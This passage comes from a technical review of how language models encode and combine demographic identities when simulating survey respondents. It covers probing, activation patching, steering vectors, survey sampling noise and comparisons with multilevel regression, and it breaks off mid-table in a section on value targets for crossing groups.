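When a prompt names two identities and the answer reflects only one, the model may not have encoded the second identity, or it may have encoded it without using it. Researchers might be able to read an unused identity directly from the model's internal state, but a missing one requires changing the prompt or retraining the model. Answers alone can't show which happened, so researchers have examined the internal states of models whose weights are public.

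### Activations, heads, probes and patches

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at each layer. Mistral-7B, the open model in the most relevant study, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer contains attention heads, which can carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, such as from "Republican" at the start of a prompt to the position where the model answers. Each layer also has a feed-forward block, whose units researchers call neurons. The last step, the unembedding, turns the final activations into a score for every possible next token.

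A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to predict something, such as a persona's political party, from the model's activations. If the probe works on new cases, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether the model does. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes.

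Probes detect single attributes easily. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) had simulated users introduce themselves to three open models by age, gender, race or socio-economic status. Separate probes for each attribute reached 100% accuracy within the first half of the layers. Because the introductions state the attribute outright, this may show little more than that the models' activations encode the words used.

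When users later discussed topics stereotypically associated with another gender, all three models' internal states shifted towards that gender, despite the gender the user had stated. Associations can therefore override an identity that a model encoded earlier. But the study concerns chatbot users rather than personas, and its users state only one attribute.

### Opinions that the output does not show

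Language models can encode a demographic label more easily than they can encode what people with that label think. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (*What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, 2026) used probes to predict the survey answers of 22 demographic groups. The probes' predictions matched people's answers 52% to 66% better than the models' own outputs did. Information about opinions appeared rapidly in the middle layers, and the researchers traced the gap between this information and the models' outputs to the unembedding.

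They also used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, and found attention-head features that respond to particular groups. Changing these features moved the models' answers towards or away from those groups. This supports the idea that models encode more about groups than they use. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) also uses internal information to improve predictions of people's preferences.

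But a probe can succeed because the activations contain information about the question rather than the group. If nearly everyone supports a policy, a probe that has learned only this will come close to every group's real answers. Robbani adds that Jahanparast and colleagues score each group only against its own answers, which doesn't show whether the model places groups correctly in relation to one another.

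### A map of 169 intersectional groups

Robbani tested this for pairs of attributes, using 15 waves of the Pew panel. The study covers 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, drawn from six pairings of demographic dimensions. Each group has at least 30 respondents.

First, Robbani measured how much answers differ between any two cells within a pairing, averaged over up to 300 questions. The measure, Wasserstein distance, accounts for how far answers move along a scale. If 10% of a group switches from "a lot" to "not at all" on a three-point scale, the distance is 0.2, because those people move two steps. Total variation distance would be 0.1.

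Next, Robbani gave Mistral-7B short descriptions of the same cells, such as a sentence describing a survey respondent as a Democrat aged 30 to 49. Robbani used four wordings to reduce the influence of any single phrase, recorded activations at the last token in 1,089 places in the model, including all 1,024 attention heads, and measured the distance between the cells' activations in each.

Finally, Robbani compared the two sets of distances:

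ρ = rank correlation of (distance between the answers of cells i and j) and (distance between their activations)

A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking pairs of cells by how similar their answers are gives the same order as ranking them by how similar their activations are. But the best of 1,024 heads can score well by luck. When the cell labels were shuffled, the best head's correlation exceeded a threshold of between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the pairing, in one run out of twenty. Robbani therefore chose the best head on part of the data and scored it on the rest, in two ways.

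| Pairing | Correlation at the best head |
|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 |

Attention head H16 in layer 11 had correlations of 0.33 to 0.67 across all six pairings. Robbani noticed it because it kept appearing among the best heads, so its selection was not fully independent of these results. Part of the correlation comes from similar wording, since "30–49" resembles "50–64" as text. After adjusting for this similarity, the head still had correlations of 0.35 to 0.59 in five pairings. For race and religion, the correlation was 0.23, which could be due to chance.

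The overall pattern also appeared in Qwen3-8B and two versions of it that other researchers had trained to simulate people. A different attention head played the general role in these models, and race with religion was again the weakest pairing. Ten billion tokens of training on human behaviour barely changed the results.

### Whether the map contains both identities

A high correlation does not prove that the model encodes both attributes. Suppose party moves people's answers by 10 units and age by 3, and the two effects are independent. A model that encoded party and ignored age would produce these distances:

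| Pair of cells | Distance between answers | Distance inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Same party, different age | 3 | 0 |
| Same age, different party | 10 | 1 |
| Different party and age | 10.4 | 1 |

If a model represented party but not age, the rank correlation across two parties and two age groups would still be 0.87. Robbani's correlation of about 0.6 for age and party could therefore come from a strong representation of one attribute and a weak representation of the other. A sharper test would compare only groups that share an attribute, such as Democrats of different ages. If the model's activations for these groups still reflected the real differences in their answers, the model would have to encode age too.

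The low correlations for race with religion are more informative, because a good representation of both attributes should produce higher ones. Survey noise doesn't explain them, since two simulated samples of the same sizes gave almost identical distances between cells. But the correlation does vary with wording. At the best head for this pairing, it was 0.16 with one wording and 0.45 with another. Race and religion are also the attributes that models tend to drop from their answers, and a weak or unstable internal representation could contribute to this.

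The model's representation of identities also changes when the prompt includes a survey question. The correlation fell in five of the six pairings, for example from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income, and rose only for race and religion, from 0.33 to 0.49. The way a model encodes identities when it reads a description is therefore a poor guide to how it encodes them while answering.

### From the map to the answer

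Robbani then tested whether Mistral-7B uses this information. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the prediction only about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, compared with a total error of 0.37. On one question, the real answers of people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, but the simulated groups' answers differed by only 1.7.

A second estimate, based on other questions, put the effect at 3.2% of the error in the base model and 3.9% in the instruction-tuned model. The instruction-tuned model more often moved in the right direction, but its error was nearly twice as large. All these figures come from the probabilities of the answer letters, so identity could have more influence when a model writes freely. Other models respond more strongly to labels. For example, GPT-4o-mini exaggerates the effect of party.

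Patching gave similarly small effects. Robbani copied the output of all 32 heads in a layer from one cell's prompt into another's and repeated this for every layer and pairing, with 12 pairs of cells and 20 questions per pairing. Only the result for race and ideology at layer 11 remained significant after the strictest corrections. That patch had 42% of the effect of replacing the identity in the prompt. However, race and ideology had one of the weakest maps, and education and income, which had one of the strongest, showed no clear effect in any layer.

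Patching only H16 never moved answers reliably in the right direction. For race and religion, it moved them slightly away from the truth on average. In all 12 pairs, it did worse than patching a randomly chosen head. So a location where groups are well arranged is not necessarily a good place to intervene.

These tests can miss information that several layers carry at once, because replacing one copy leaves the others in place. They also don't isolate the second identity, because the patch copies everything the head outputs about the other combination of identities. Copying activations between two Republican personas of different races would avoid this second problem, since any change in the answer would come from race.

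In the last experiment, Robbani bypassed the model's output and used a probe to predict real answers from only the general head's 128 numbers. The probe's predictions were 21% to 31% more accurate than the model's, even for cells on which Robbani had not fitted it. For age and party, Robbani also included a baseline that ignores the group and predicts the other cells' average real answer to the same question.

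| Age and party | Distance from real answers |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 0.300 |
| Best probe | 0.211 |
| Average of other groups, ignoring identity | 0.133 |

The baseline scored much better, so most of the probes' advantage comes from the question rather than the group. The probes also failed to order the groups correctly on individual questions. Their rank correlations with the real order were between −0.05 and 0.07, compared with 0.06 to 0.11 for the model's own answers. A perfect method would reach 0.81 to 0.86.

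Mistral-7B therefore seems to encode a rough arrangement of groups that barely affects its answers. It also seems to lack usable detail about how those groups differ on a particular question, so reading its activations would not recover the views of Black Republicans.

### Identities that converge in the upper layers

*Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models lose distinctions between identities before they produce an answer. The researchers gave four open models detailed profiles of 500 people and recorded the activations at the last token. The activations for different profiles moved apart in the middle layers and closer together again in the upper layers. The researchers call this convergence diversity collapse. It differs from persona manifold collapse, in which profiles become more alike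 as they gain attributes.

The convergence could be a result of similar answers rather than their cause. In the upper layers, the activations at the last token increasingly represent the next token. If 500 personas are all about to choose option 2, their activations should become more alike even if the model has used every attribute. Comparing personas that give the same answer with personas that give different ones would help to separate these explanations. The plots also cover only one question.

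Activations can also move closer together without losing their arrangement. In Robbani's study, the average correlation across heads for age and party was 0.47 in the second quarter of Mistral-7B's layers and 0.42 in the last quarter. For race and religion, it kept rising, from 0.09 in the first quarter to 0.17 in the last. These results fit better with Jahanparast and colleagues' finding that much of the loss occurs at the final unembedding.

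To counteract the convergence, Wang, Zhou and colleagues add identity vectors to the activations while the model runs. For each value of an attribute, such as "female", a model answers 40 questions under five role instructions. The vector is the average activation for that value minus the average for all values of the attribute. The method also adds random noise so that personas with the same attributes differ. It gives each persona one of five languages, each with its own vector.

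The researchers scored the method on 259 World Values Survey questions by KL divergence, which is zero when simulated and real answers have the same distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.484 with the full method and 0.971 without the demographic vectors. It was 0.724 without the noise, so a good part of the gain comes from making the answers more varied. The test compares 100 simulated people with the whole population and does not score groups defined by several identities at once. The vectors cover 13 attributes, including religion and income, but not race or political party.

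### Neurons that respond to labels

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* looks for the effect of labels in individual neurons. For each text, the study recorded the ten most active neurons in every layer while a model answered, once with a demographic label and once without. It then calculated the share of neurons that appeared only with the label:

p = |N_label \ N_none| / |N_label|

If the list contains 300 neurons with the label, and 60 of them were not on the list without it, p is 20%.

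The researchers expected labels with a higher share to bring the model closer to human ratings. Among 25 combinations of model and task, the expected correlation was clear only for Llama and Qwen on toxicity, at 0.74 and 0.77. In four other combinations the correlation was significantly negative, reaching −0.98 for Gemma on emotion. Labels activated the most new neurons in DeepSeek, but no label improved its agreement with human ratings.

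Most of these results can be explained if labels that change more neurons have a larger effect on the answer. That effect helps when a label is informative and hurts when it misleads. Every label made Gemma worse on emotion, so the labels with the largest effect hurt its performance most.

The study examined neurons only for single labels, although it had already run prompts with every combination. A follow-up could easily check whether the neurons for "Black" and for "Republican" are both active when a prompt names both. It should measure how active each neuron is rather than list only ten neurons per layer, because one label's neurons could displace the other's from the list. This could look like dominance even if the weaker label's neurons remained active.

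Neurons also rarely correspond to a single identity. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) identified neurons associated with race and ethnicity in three open models. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promoted Chinese surnames, and another promoted words such as "Jamaica", "Caribbean" and "jazz". When clinical notes mentioned a patient's language or country rather than race, the neurons linked to White patients were often associated with Russia.

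Hu and colleagues then reversed and amplified the activity of selected neurons. This changed some biased predictions, but race still had substantial effects. The representation of race is spread out and mixed with geography, language and culture. This makes race harder to add to another attribute, because the two are likely to share some components.

### What happens when vectors are added

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. With two attributes, the new activation is

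h′ = h + a·v_A + b·v_B

where h is the original activation, v_A and v_B are the attribute vectors, and a and b set their strength. If later layers preserved both changes, this would be a way to build an intersectional persona without relying on the prompt.

The vectors for different identities may overlap, which is an obstacle to adding them. Suppose "Republican" moves a model's state two units towards Republican. "Black" moves it two units in a direction that represents race and, because the model associates Black Americans with Democrats, one unit away from Republican. The sum is only one unit towards Republican. This could be right if Black Republicans are less typical of the party. It could also be double counting, because the association is useful for guessing a person's party when it is unknown, and this persona's party is already given. Overlapping survey margins cause the same problem.

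When two attribute vectors differ in length, cosine similarity can hide the shorter one. If v_A has length 4, v_B has length 1 and they are at right angles, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with v_A and 0.24 with v_B, so v_A appears to dominate even though the sum contains both vectors in full. Strengthening the shorter vector is risky because models rescale activations between layers, so a very long vector reduces the relative weight of everything else. Large changes can also push activations into ranges the model does not normally use. When Robbani amplified patches fivefold, answers moved away from the target group in all three pairings tested.

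Even if a model adds two identity vectors exactly, their effects on its output percentages may not be additive. The unembedding produces scores that correspond to log-odds, so adding the vectors just before it would roughly add their effects on the log-odds. Adding them in an earlier layer has less predictable effects, because each later layer can combine them differently.

Most experiments with several steering vectors concern personality, style or general behaviour. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) steered traits such as short-sightedness and wealth-seeking. Merging several vectors into one mostly failed, but adding them separately at different places in the model was more promising.

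Wang, Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison with their 13 demographic vectors in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Where the vectors enter | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Each at its own chosen layer | 0.484 |
| All at 70% of the model's depth | 0.531 |
| All at 80% | 0.685 |
| No demographic vectors | 0.971 |
| All at 50% | 0.980 |
| Each at a random layer, two attempts | 1.047 and 1.409 |

Spreading the vectors across layers worked best, but the researchers had chosen each layer because it gave the lowest divergence, which favours that arrangement. Adding all the vectors at 70% depth worked almost as well, so interference between them need not be severe. The poor results at random layers suggest that the choice of layer matters more than keeping the vectors apart. These figures don't show whether the persona kept every attribute, because a few influential vectors could produce most of the improvement.

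Findings about personality may not carry over to demographics. A vector for cheerfulness can make every sentence more cheerful, but a vector for "Black" has to move answers about policing one way, move answers about taxes another way, and barely change answers on many other subjects. Later layers therefore have to turn the same vector into a different change for each question.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues adapted a method for steering character traits to steer demographic identities instead. Its simulated answers were less accurate than those from a written profile in three of the four models, and only slightly more accurate in the fourth. They tested only one steering depth and strength, so a better setting might narrow the gap.

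### A direct test of vector addition

The idea that a combination of identities might have its own vector predates chatbots. Word embeddings represent words as vectors, so researchers can measure how close "Black women" is to "women" or to "Black". Lepori (2020), in *Unequal Representations*, found that embeddings represented Black women as less feminine than White women and less Black than Black men, which in effect made White the default for women and male the default for Black people.

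These results don't describe current models, but they show how adding identity vectors can go wrong. If a model learns "woman" mainly from text about White women and "Black" mainly from text about Black men, the sum of the two vectors combines two groups that both exclude Black women. Crenshaw made the same objection to the way courts combined sex and race discrimination.

Robbani's study measures distances between cells, which does not show whether a cell's vector is the sum of its attributes' vectors. To test this, a researcher could record activations for prompts that name no attribute, one attribute and both, with otherwise identical wording. Let h_pop be the activation for an average American and d_A = h_A − h_pop the change caused by attribute A. One would then fit

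d_AB ≈ α·d_A + β·d_B

The weights mean the same as they do for survey answers, and the part that no weights can reproduce would be specific to the combination. Subtracting h_pop is essential because all persona prompts share most of their activations. In Mistral-7B, the vectors for the 169 cells point in almost the same direction before the subtraction, so even unrelated personas look similar.

The prompts should name the attributes in both orders, since the second attribute is closer to the token where the researcher records the activations. Repeating the test with several wordings would show how much the vectors vary by chance. The test should also include survey questions, because the arrangement of groups changes when the model has a question to answer.

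A second step would test whether the answers depend on the sum. While the model processes a prompt about a Black Republican, the researcher would replace d_AB with d_A + d_B and record the new answer. If the original vector contains almost no information about race, and the replacement moves the answers closer to those of real Black Republicans, the model would have lost that information while combining the identities. If the original vector contains both attributes in full but the answers reflect only party, the loss occurs later, and making the same replacement at successive layers could show where.

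## How well small subgroups are represented

The seven attributes in Rennard and Xypolopoulos's study have 4, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5 and 6 possible values, which makes 21,600 full combinations. A wave of the Pew panel has between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents. Even if every respondent in the largest wave had a different combination, more than half of the combinations would have no respondents.

| Attributes combined | Possible cells | Average respondents per cell |
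|---|---|---|
| One | 31 | 570 to 2,308 |
| Two | 405 | 131 to 530 |
| Three | 2,885 | 31 to 124 |
| All seven | 21,600 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

These averages hide large differences, because some attributes rarely occur together. In a sample of 5,000 people that is 12% Black and 28% Republican, about 168 people would be both if race and party were unrelated. But the rarest pairs in the Pew data, such as Black Republicans and Republican atheists, occur only about 0.14 times as often as they would by chance. At that rate, the sample would include about 24 Black Republicans.

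### Scarce text and scarce respondents

Small groups are scarce both in the text that models learn from and in the surveys researchers use to check them. Wang and colleagues point out that people rarely state their demographic identity in what they write online. A Black Republican posting about taxes usually mentions neither race nor party, so a model cannot learn from the post what Black Republicans think about taxes. Wang and colleagues also cite an estimate that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet, and they add that text contains little about cultures that rely on oral tradition.

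Some researchers argue that training flattens differences within groups because it rewards a model for predicting the most likely text. This is only partly convincing, since the usual training loss is lowest when the model's predictions match the real frequencies. A view that 10% of women express should therefore appear in about 10% of the answers. But if White women wrote most of the text, even a model that matched the frequencies perfectly would answer for "a woman" mostly as White women do.

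The shortage of survey data is a separate problem. People write a lot about non-binary people, for example, but OpinionQA has no category for non-binary or Middle Eastern respondents, so it cannot be used to check how well a model describes either group.

### How much of the error comes from the survey

Even a perfect simulation would seem wrong for a small subgroup, because the survey's own figures are uncertain there. The formula for this noise floor combines three facts. In a sample of n people, the share who choose option i has a standard error of √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n), where pᵢ is the true share in the subgroup. The average absolute value of a normally distributed error is √(2/π) times its standard error. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute errors across all options.

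Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked the formula against the differences between random halves of the same cell. These differences are about twice the noise floor, because each half has half as many people (a factor of √2) and both halves contain errors (another √2). The observed differences were 1% to 2% larger than the formula predicts.

| Attributes | Difference between halves | Approximate noise floor | GPT-4o-mini's error |
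|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.212 |
| Two | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.238 |
| Three | 0.147 | 0.074 | 0.269 |

The model's error is far above the noise floor in every row. Rennard and Xypolopoulos also conclude that the error hardly changes as attributes are added, after allowing for the rising noise, but that depends on how much noise one subtracts. Subtracting the full difference between halves leaves 0.13, 0.12 and 0.12, which is flat. Subtracting only the noise floor leaves 0.17, 0.18 and 0.20, a slight rise. The true values may lie in between, because the researchers split only cells with at least 40 people, so the floor in the table leaves out the noisiest cells.

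GPT-4o-mini's answers also varied when the researchers repeated the same questions, changing by 0.12 on average regardless of how many attributes the prompt named. If a typical group of real people who share two attributes is split in half, the two halves' answers differ by as much. Averaging the model's answers over many repeats would smooth out this variation but would not correct its consistent mistakes.

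### Whether unusual combinations are harder

In the raw Pew results, models did worst on people whose attributes rarely go together. For Republican atheists, GPT-4o-mini's error was 0.277. Rennard and Xypolopoulos estimate that sampling noise contributes 0.099 of this because few Republican atheists answered. The remaining 0.178 is less than the error for a typical combination.

Across all combinations, rarer ones no longer had larger errors after the same correction. Common combinations instead tended to have slightly larger errors, though the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.13).

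But the correction probably removes too much. Suppose a model is 20 points off on an answer option, and the survey's own error is 5 points up or down. The measured error will be either 15 or 25 points, which averages 20, so the noise adds nothing on average. Subtracting 5 points would make the model look better than it is. Rennard and Xypolopoulos acknowledge that their subtraction overcorrects when the model's error is much larger than the noise. The overcorrection is largest in the smallest cells, so it could hide a real drop in accuracy for rare combinations.

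A second test avoids this problem by applying no correction and using only cells with at least 100 respondents. It showed no relation between rarity and error (a correlation of 0.04, which could be due to chance). But it leaves out groups such as Black Republicans, which have roughly thirty respondents in a wave. The evidence against a penalty for rarity is therefore good for moderately unusual combinations but weaker for the rarest ones.

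Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, did find a penalty for incongruous personas. They gave seven models personas that combined a demographic group with an opinion, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. A persona was incongruous if people in the group are less likely than others to hold the opinion. The models wrote 50 statements for each persona, and GPT-4 judged which side of the issue each statement supported.

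| Statements that support the persona's opinion | No group named | Opinion typical of group | Opinion untypical of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The average gap between typical and untypical opinions was 9.7 points. Naming a group made almost no difference when the group fit the opinion. When it did not fit, some statements shifted towards the group's stereotypical view, even though the prompt stated the opposite opinion. The best model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, showed a clear gap only for politics, and the models tested are now outdated.

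Rennard and Xypolopoulos suggest that survey noise may explain earlier reports of a penalty. Survey noise cannot explain this gap, because the statements were compared with the opinion given in the prompt rather than with a subgroup's survey responses.

| | Liu and colleagues | Rennard and Xypolopoulos |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | One demographic group and one opinion | Two or three demographic attributes |
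| Task | Write a statement | State how a group would answer |
| Standard | The opinion in the prompt | The real group's answers |
| Effect of survey noise on the score | None | Large in small cells |

The two results are compatible, because a model can lapse into a stereotype when it writes for an unusual persona and still be no less accurate about rare groups than about common ones. Dominance would even produce this pattern in the Pew test. If the effects of each attribute on real answers add together and the model ignores race, its error equals the effect of race, however common the other attribute is among people of that race. Incongruous personas also aren't necessarily rare. By Liu and colleagues' count, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the other side.

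### Fifteen groups defined by race and gender

Lutz and colleagues tested free text from five open models for 15 groups, which combine five racial or ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and White) with three genders (woman, man and non-binary). The models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles, with 100 responses for every group and prompt.

The researchers counted marked words, which appear significantly more often for a group than for White or male personas. They also measured how much the texts for each group differ from one another in meaning. Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas generally had more marked words and less varied texts. Typical marked words were "resilience" and "strength" for Black women, "faith" for Middle Eastern personas, and "identity" for non-binary personas of every race.

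The prompt strongly affected the language of the self-descriptions. When one model was asked to think of a Hispanic person, with the ethnicity stated as a label, 98.8% of its self-descriptions were not in English. When the same information was presented as an interview, all of them were in English. For other groups, the models rarely used another language.

Only eight of the groups appear in the survey data that Lutz and colleagues used for closed questions, and the groups ranked differently on these questions. In the most accurate model, OLMo-2-7B, simulated answers were closest to real ones for Black personas (a Wasserstein distance of 0.12) and furthest for White personas (0.15 to 0.16). So a group can have stereotyped self-descriptions but relatively accurate survey answers. Interviews that stated race and gender as labels lowered the average distance from 0.14 to 0.12, but surnames did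 not lower it in this model.

Most of the differences the study reports are between racial groups or between gender groups. It does not test whether models represent a combination such as Hispanic and non-binary less well than the results for each identity alone would suggest.

### Too little variety or too much

Wang and colleagues found that language models simulating identity groups gave less varied answers than real members of those groups on nearly every measure. They collected 100 free-text answers to each question from people in each of 16 groups, including Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and compared them with 100 answers from each of four models from 2023. The researchers sorted the answers into five categories, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of them.

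One question asked what it is like to be non-binary in America. The models often wrote about other people ignoring their pronouns, while some real respondents explained that non-binary people use different pronouns and disagree about who counts as non-binary. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, made GPT-4's text incoherent before its ideas became as varied as people's.

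Rennard and Xypolopoulos report the opposite, that simulated groups disagree more than real ones. They measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when everyone chooses the same option and highest when all options are equally popular. GPT-4o-mini's distributions had 0.18 more entropy than real ones for one attribute, 0.21 more for two and 0.23 more for three. Changing a 60/30/10 split to 40/36/24 raises entropy by about 0.18. Part of the excess arises because the model assigns too many people to "Refused". Without that option, the differences fall to between 0.09 and 0.13.

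The form of the prompt explains most of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues had a model speak as one person 100 times, while Rennard and Xypolopoulos had GPT-4o-mini state how 1,000 people would answer. Rennard and Xypolopoulos note that answers were more concentrated when their models played individuals or when they read the probabilities of the answer letters. Lutz and colleagues also read these probabilities and found that Llama-3.3-70B gave more than 99.9% to a single option in 88% of cases. Rennard and Xypolopoulos's conclusion that flattening happens between groups and not within them therefore applies only to prompts that ask for a whole distribution.

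Post-training may also reduce variety. In Liu and colleagues' study, models tuned on human preferences kept more closely to the persona's opinion but expressed it in a narrower range of ways. On a measure of how much statements differ in meaning, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19, while two models without preference training scored above 0.5.

More varied opinions don't make a simulation accurate if the model assigns them to the wrong people. A simulated group could have the right overall split between supporters and opponents of a policy but show most older members opposing it when most older people actually support it.

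### Evidence from outside the United States

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, tested this kind of mistake across countries. They used up to 687 World Values Survey cells, each defined by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The questions covered happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra and open models with up to 31 billion parameters.

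They scored three properties. Accuracy is how close the simulated answers are to each cell's real ones. Adaptability is how closely the typical distance between simulated cells matches that between real cells. Structure is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, so it shows whether the model makes the right groups similar. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three, so one very low value pulls it down.

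Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method, the median accuracy was 0.83 and the median structure 0.06. Even with perfect adaptability, those two values would give an overall score of 0.37. Structure was lower than both accuracy and adaptability in 159 of the 164 combinations. Survey noise would keep even a perfect simulation below 1 on structure, especially with small subgroups, but noise alone seems unlikely to explain a value so close to zero. A model's answers can therefore be roughly right for every group, because most groups answer alike, and still give little indication of which groups differ.

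The researchers also fine-tuned six open models on answers from Germany or Mexico. For Mexico, this brought the models' average answer closer to the survey's by 0.038, but the overall score for differences among Mexicans fell by 0.010. The training used the country's aggregate answers, so it did little to teach the models how Mexicans differ from one another.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test for Indigenous groups. Existing surveys contain little data to test against, and the ten Indigenous raters in Homan and colleagues' chatbot study came from several distinct peoples. A good average result for a country would not show that a model represents that country's Indigenous citizens.

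### Training a model on survey answers

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) trains models on data that provides the link between identity and opinion that ordinary text lacks. Its dataset, SubPOP, pairs descriptions of groups with their real answers to 3,229 Pew questions. The model is trained to predict what share of a group chose each answer.

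The researchers then tested four models on about 500 Pew questions from other waves, for 22 groups that each share one attribute. Training cut the average Wasserstein distance for Llama-3-70B from 0.138 to 0.094, compared with 0.031 between two samples of real people.

The improvement extended to groups that were absent from the training data. SubPOP contains no age groups, yet the trained Llama-2-7B's distance for people aged 65 and over fell from 0.195 to 0.115. The researchers express such gains as the share of the avoidable error that training removes:

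(0.195 − 0.115) / (0.195 − 0.013) = 44%

Here, the expected difference from sampling alone is 0.013. The four age groups averaged 44.7%, close to the 46.7% for groups in the training data.

Part of this gain could come from the model predicting Americans' answers better in general. To test this, Suh and colleagues compared the model's answers for one education level with real people's answers at another. The further apart the levels were, the more the answers differed, as happens among real people, so the model's answers do depend on the education label. This held even though the model had trained on only two of the six levels. The other four are close to or between those two, though, which makes them easier to predict than an entirely new kind of group.

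None of these results concerns subgroups defined by more than one identity, which Suh and colleagues name as an open question. A model that has learned how Black Americans and Republicans answer could use only one of those identities when prompted with both. Researchers could test this by training a model on many pairs of attributes and withholding others. If the training data included Black Democrats and White Republicans but no Black Republicans, the model's prediction for Black Republicans would show whether it had learned to combine the two identities. The prediction would be useful only if it were more accurate than the additive formula on the same data.

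### Estimating a rare cell by simulation or by survey methods

Multilevel regression, the first step of MRP, is the established way to estimate a cell with few respondents. Suppose that a survey includes thirty Black Republicans and that opinion among them is evenly divided. The standard error of their answer is about 9 points. Suppose also that real cells typically depart from the additive prediction by 3 points, and that the survey measures the margins precisely. The regression then keeps this fraction of the departure it observes in the cell:

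3² / (3² + 9²) = 0.10

MRP's typical error is about 3 points instead of 9. But if Black Republicans differ from the prediction by 10 points, the estimate will move only about 1 point toward their actual views and miss by about 9. MRP is accurate for small subgroups as long as they are close to what their attributes predict.

A language model's error can be compared with that of a small poll. GPT-4o-mini's average error for pairs was 0.238, about what you would get by polling eight people on a question with four equally popular options, or fifteen people after subtracting the survey's noise. GPT-5.5's error was about 36% lower on the two waves it covered. If that held generally, the model would be as accurate as a poll of between 20 and 55 people. For a cell of thirty, it would be roughly as accurate as asking the thirty people directly, but still less accurate than adding the shifts from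 real margins.

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Expected error for a rare pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling the cell | Respondents from the cell | They are typical of it | About 0.13 with thirty people and four equally popular options |
| MRP | A survey of the wider population, plus population counts for weighting | The cell is close to its additive prediction | Small if the assumption holds, large for exceptions |
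| Prompting a model | None, except to check the result | The model knows both groups and combines them | 0.24 on average for GPT-4o-mini |
| Training on survey answers | Many groups' answers to many questions | What the model learns about single attributes carries over to pairs | Unknown |

Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, compared the methods. The preregistered study used a Korean survey of 8,675 people to estimate how many men and women in each of seven age bands use services such as YouTube and messaging apps. Kim drew samples of 50 to 800 respondents and also removed each of the 14 age and sex groups in turn, to test how well the methods estimate a group with no respondents.

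With 100 respondents, the multilevel model was about as accurate as averaging each cell's answers with 400 respondents. Simulated respondents from two language models, Gemini and EXAONE, did not reliably beat the multilevel model in any preregistered comparison. One tested method used the simulated answer as a starting estimate for each cell and updated it with real data. If a cell had no real respondents, the method returned the simulated answer unchanged, however large the overall sample was.

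The simulations still contained useful information. In an analysis that was not preregistered, Kim added the simulated rates to the multilevel model as a predictor. The regression could then use the observed cells to estimate how much weight to give the simulated rates, and apply that weight to the missing cell. This improved the estimates for missing cells at every sample size with one language model and at the smallest sizes with the other.

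Simulated respondents can also fail to represent a subgroup because the persona set leaves out some of its members, which is easy to check in advance. The set Kim used contained nobody under 19, so its "teenagers" were all 19, while the survey's teenagers were 10 to 19.

Sex and age are a fairly easy test because behaviour often changes gradually with age, so a missing cell can be estimated from the age groups on either side. Black Republicans have no such adjacent groups. The test items also concern media use rather than opinions. The result supports using MRP as the benchmark for other methods, but it does not show how large MRP's advantage would be for race and party.

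To combine MRP's estimates for individual cells into an estimate for a larger group, researchers need to know how many people have each full combination of attributes. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, notes that public census tables often don't contain these counts. If 30% of a state's adults are over 65 and 40% have a degree, the share with both attributes could be anything from 0% to 30%. Marbach's method calculates the lowest and highest estimates consistent with the published totals, and in two well-known applications the range was narrow enough to be informative. The problem is greater for party and religion because the American census asks about neither, so researchers also have to estimate the size of these groups from surveys.

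## What this implies for value targets defined over crossing groups

A developer who builds a value target from groups' views has to choose the groups, a question to ask them, and a rule for turning their answers into behaviour. For example, the question could be whether an assistant should suggest talking to a religious leader when a user asks for marriage advice. The rule could be that the assistant makes this suggestion by default only if at least 75% of each group approves.

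*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two choices that a general appeal to pluralism leaves open. The first is whether the model should respond to disagreement by presenting the range of reasonable views, adopting a particular view on request, or matching the population's mix of answers. The second is whether the judgements that define success should come from the whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. When subgroups cross, the developer must also decide whether to use the judgements of women and of Muslims separately (the margins) or those of Muslim women (a cell).

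### Why margins do not determine cells

Suppose that Muslim women, Muslim men, non-Muslim women and non-Muslim men each make up a quarter of a population. The table shows two ways they might answer the question about marriage advice.

| Approval | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim women | 50% | 90% |
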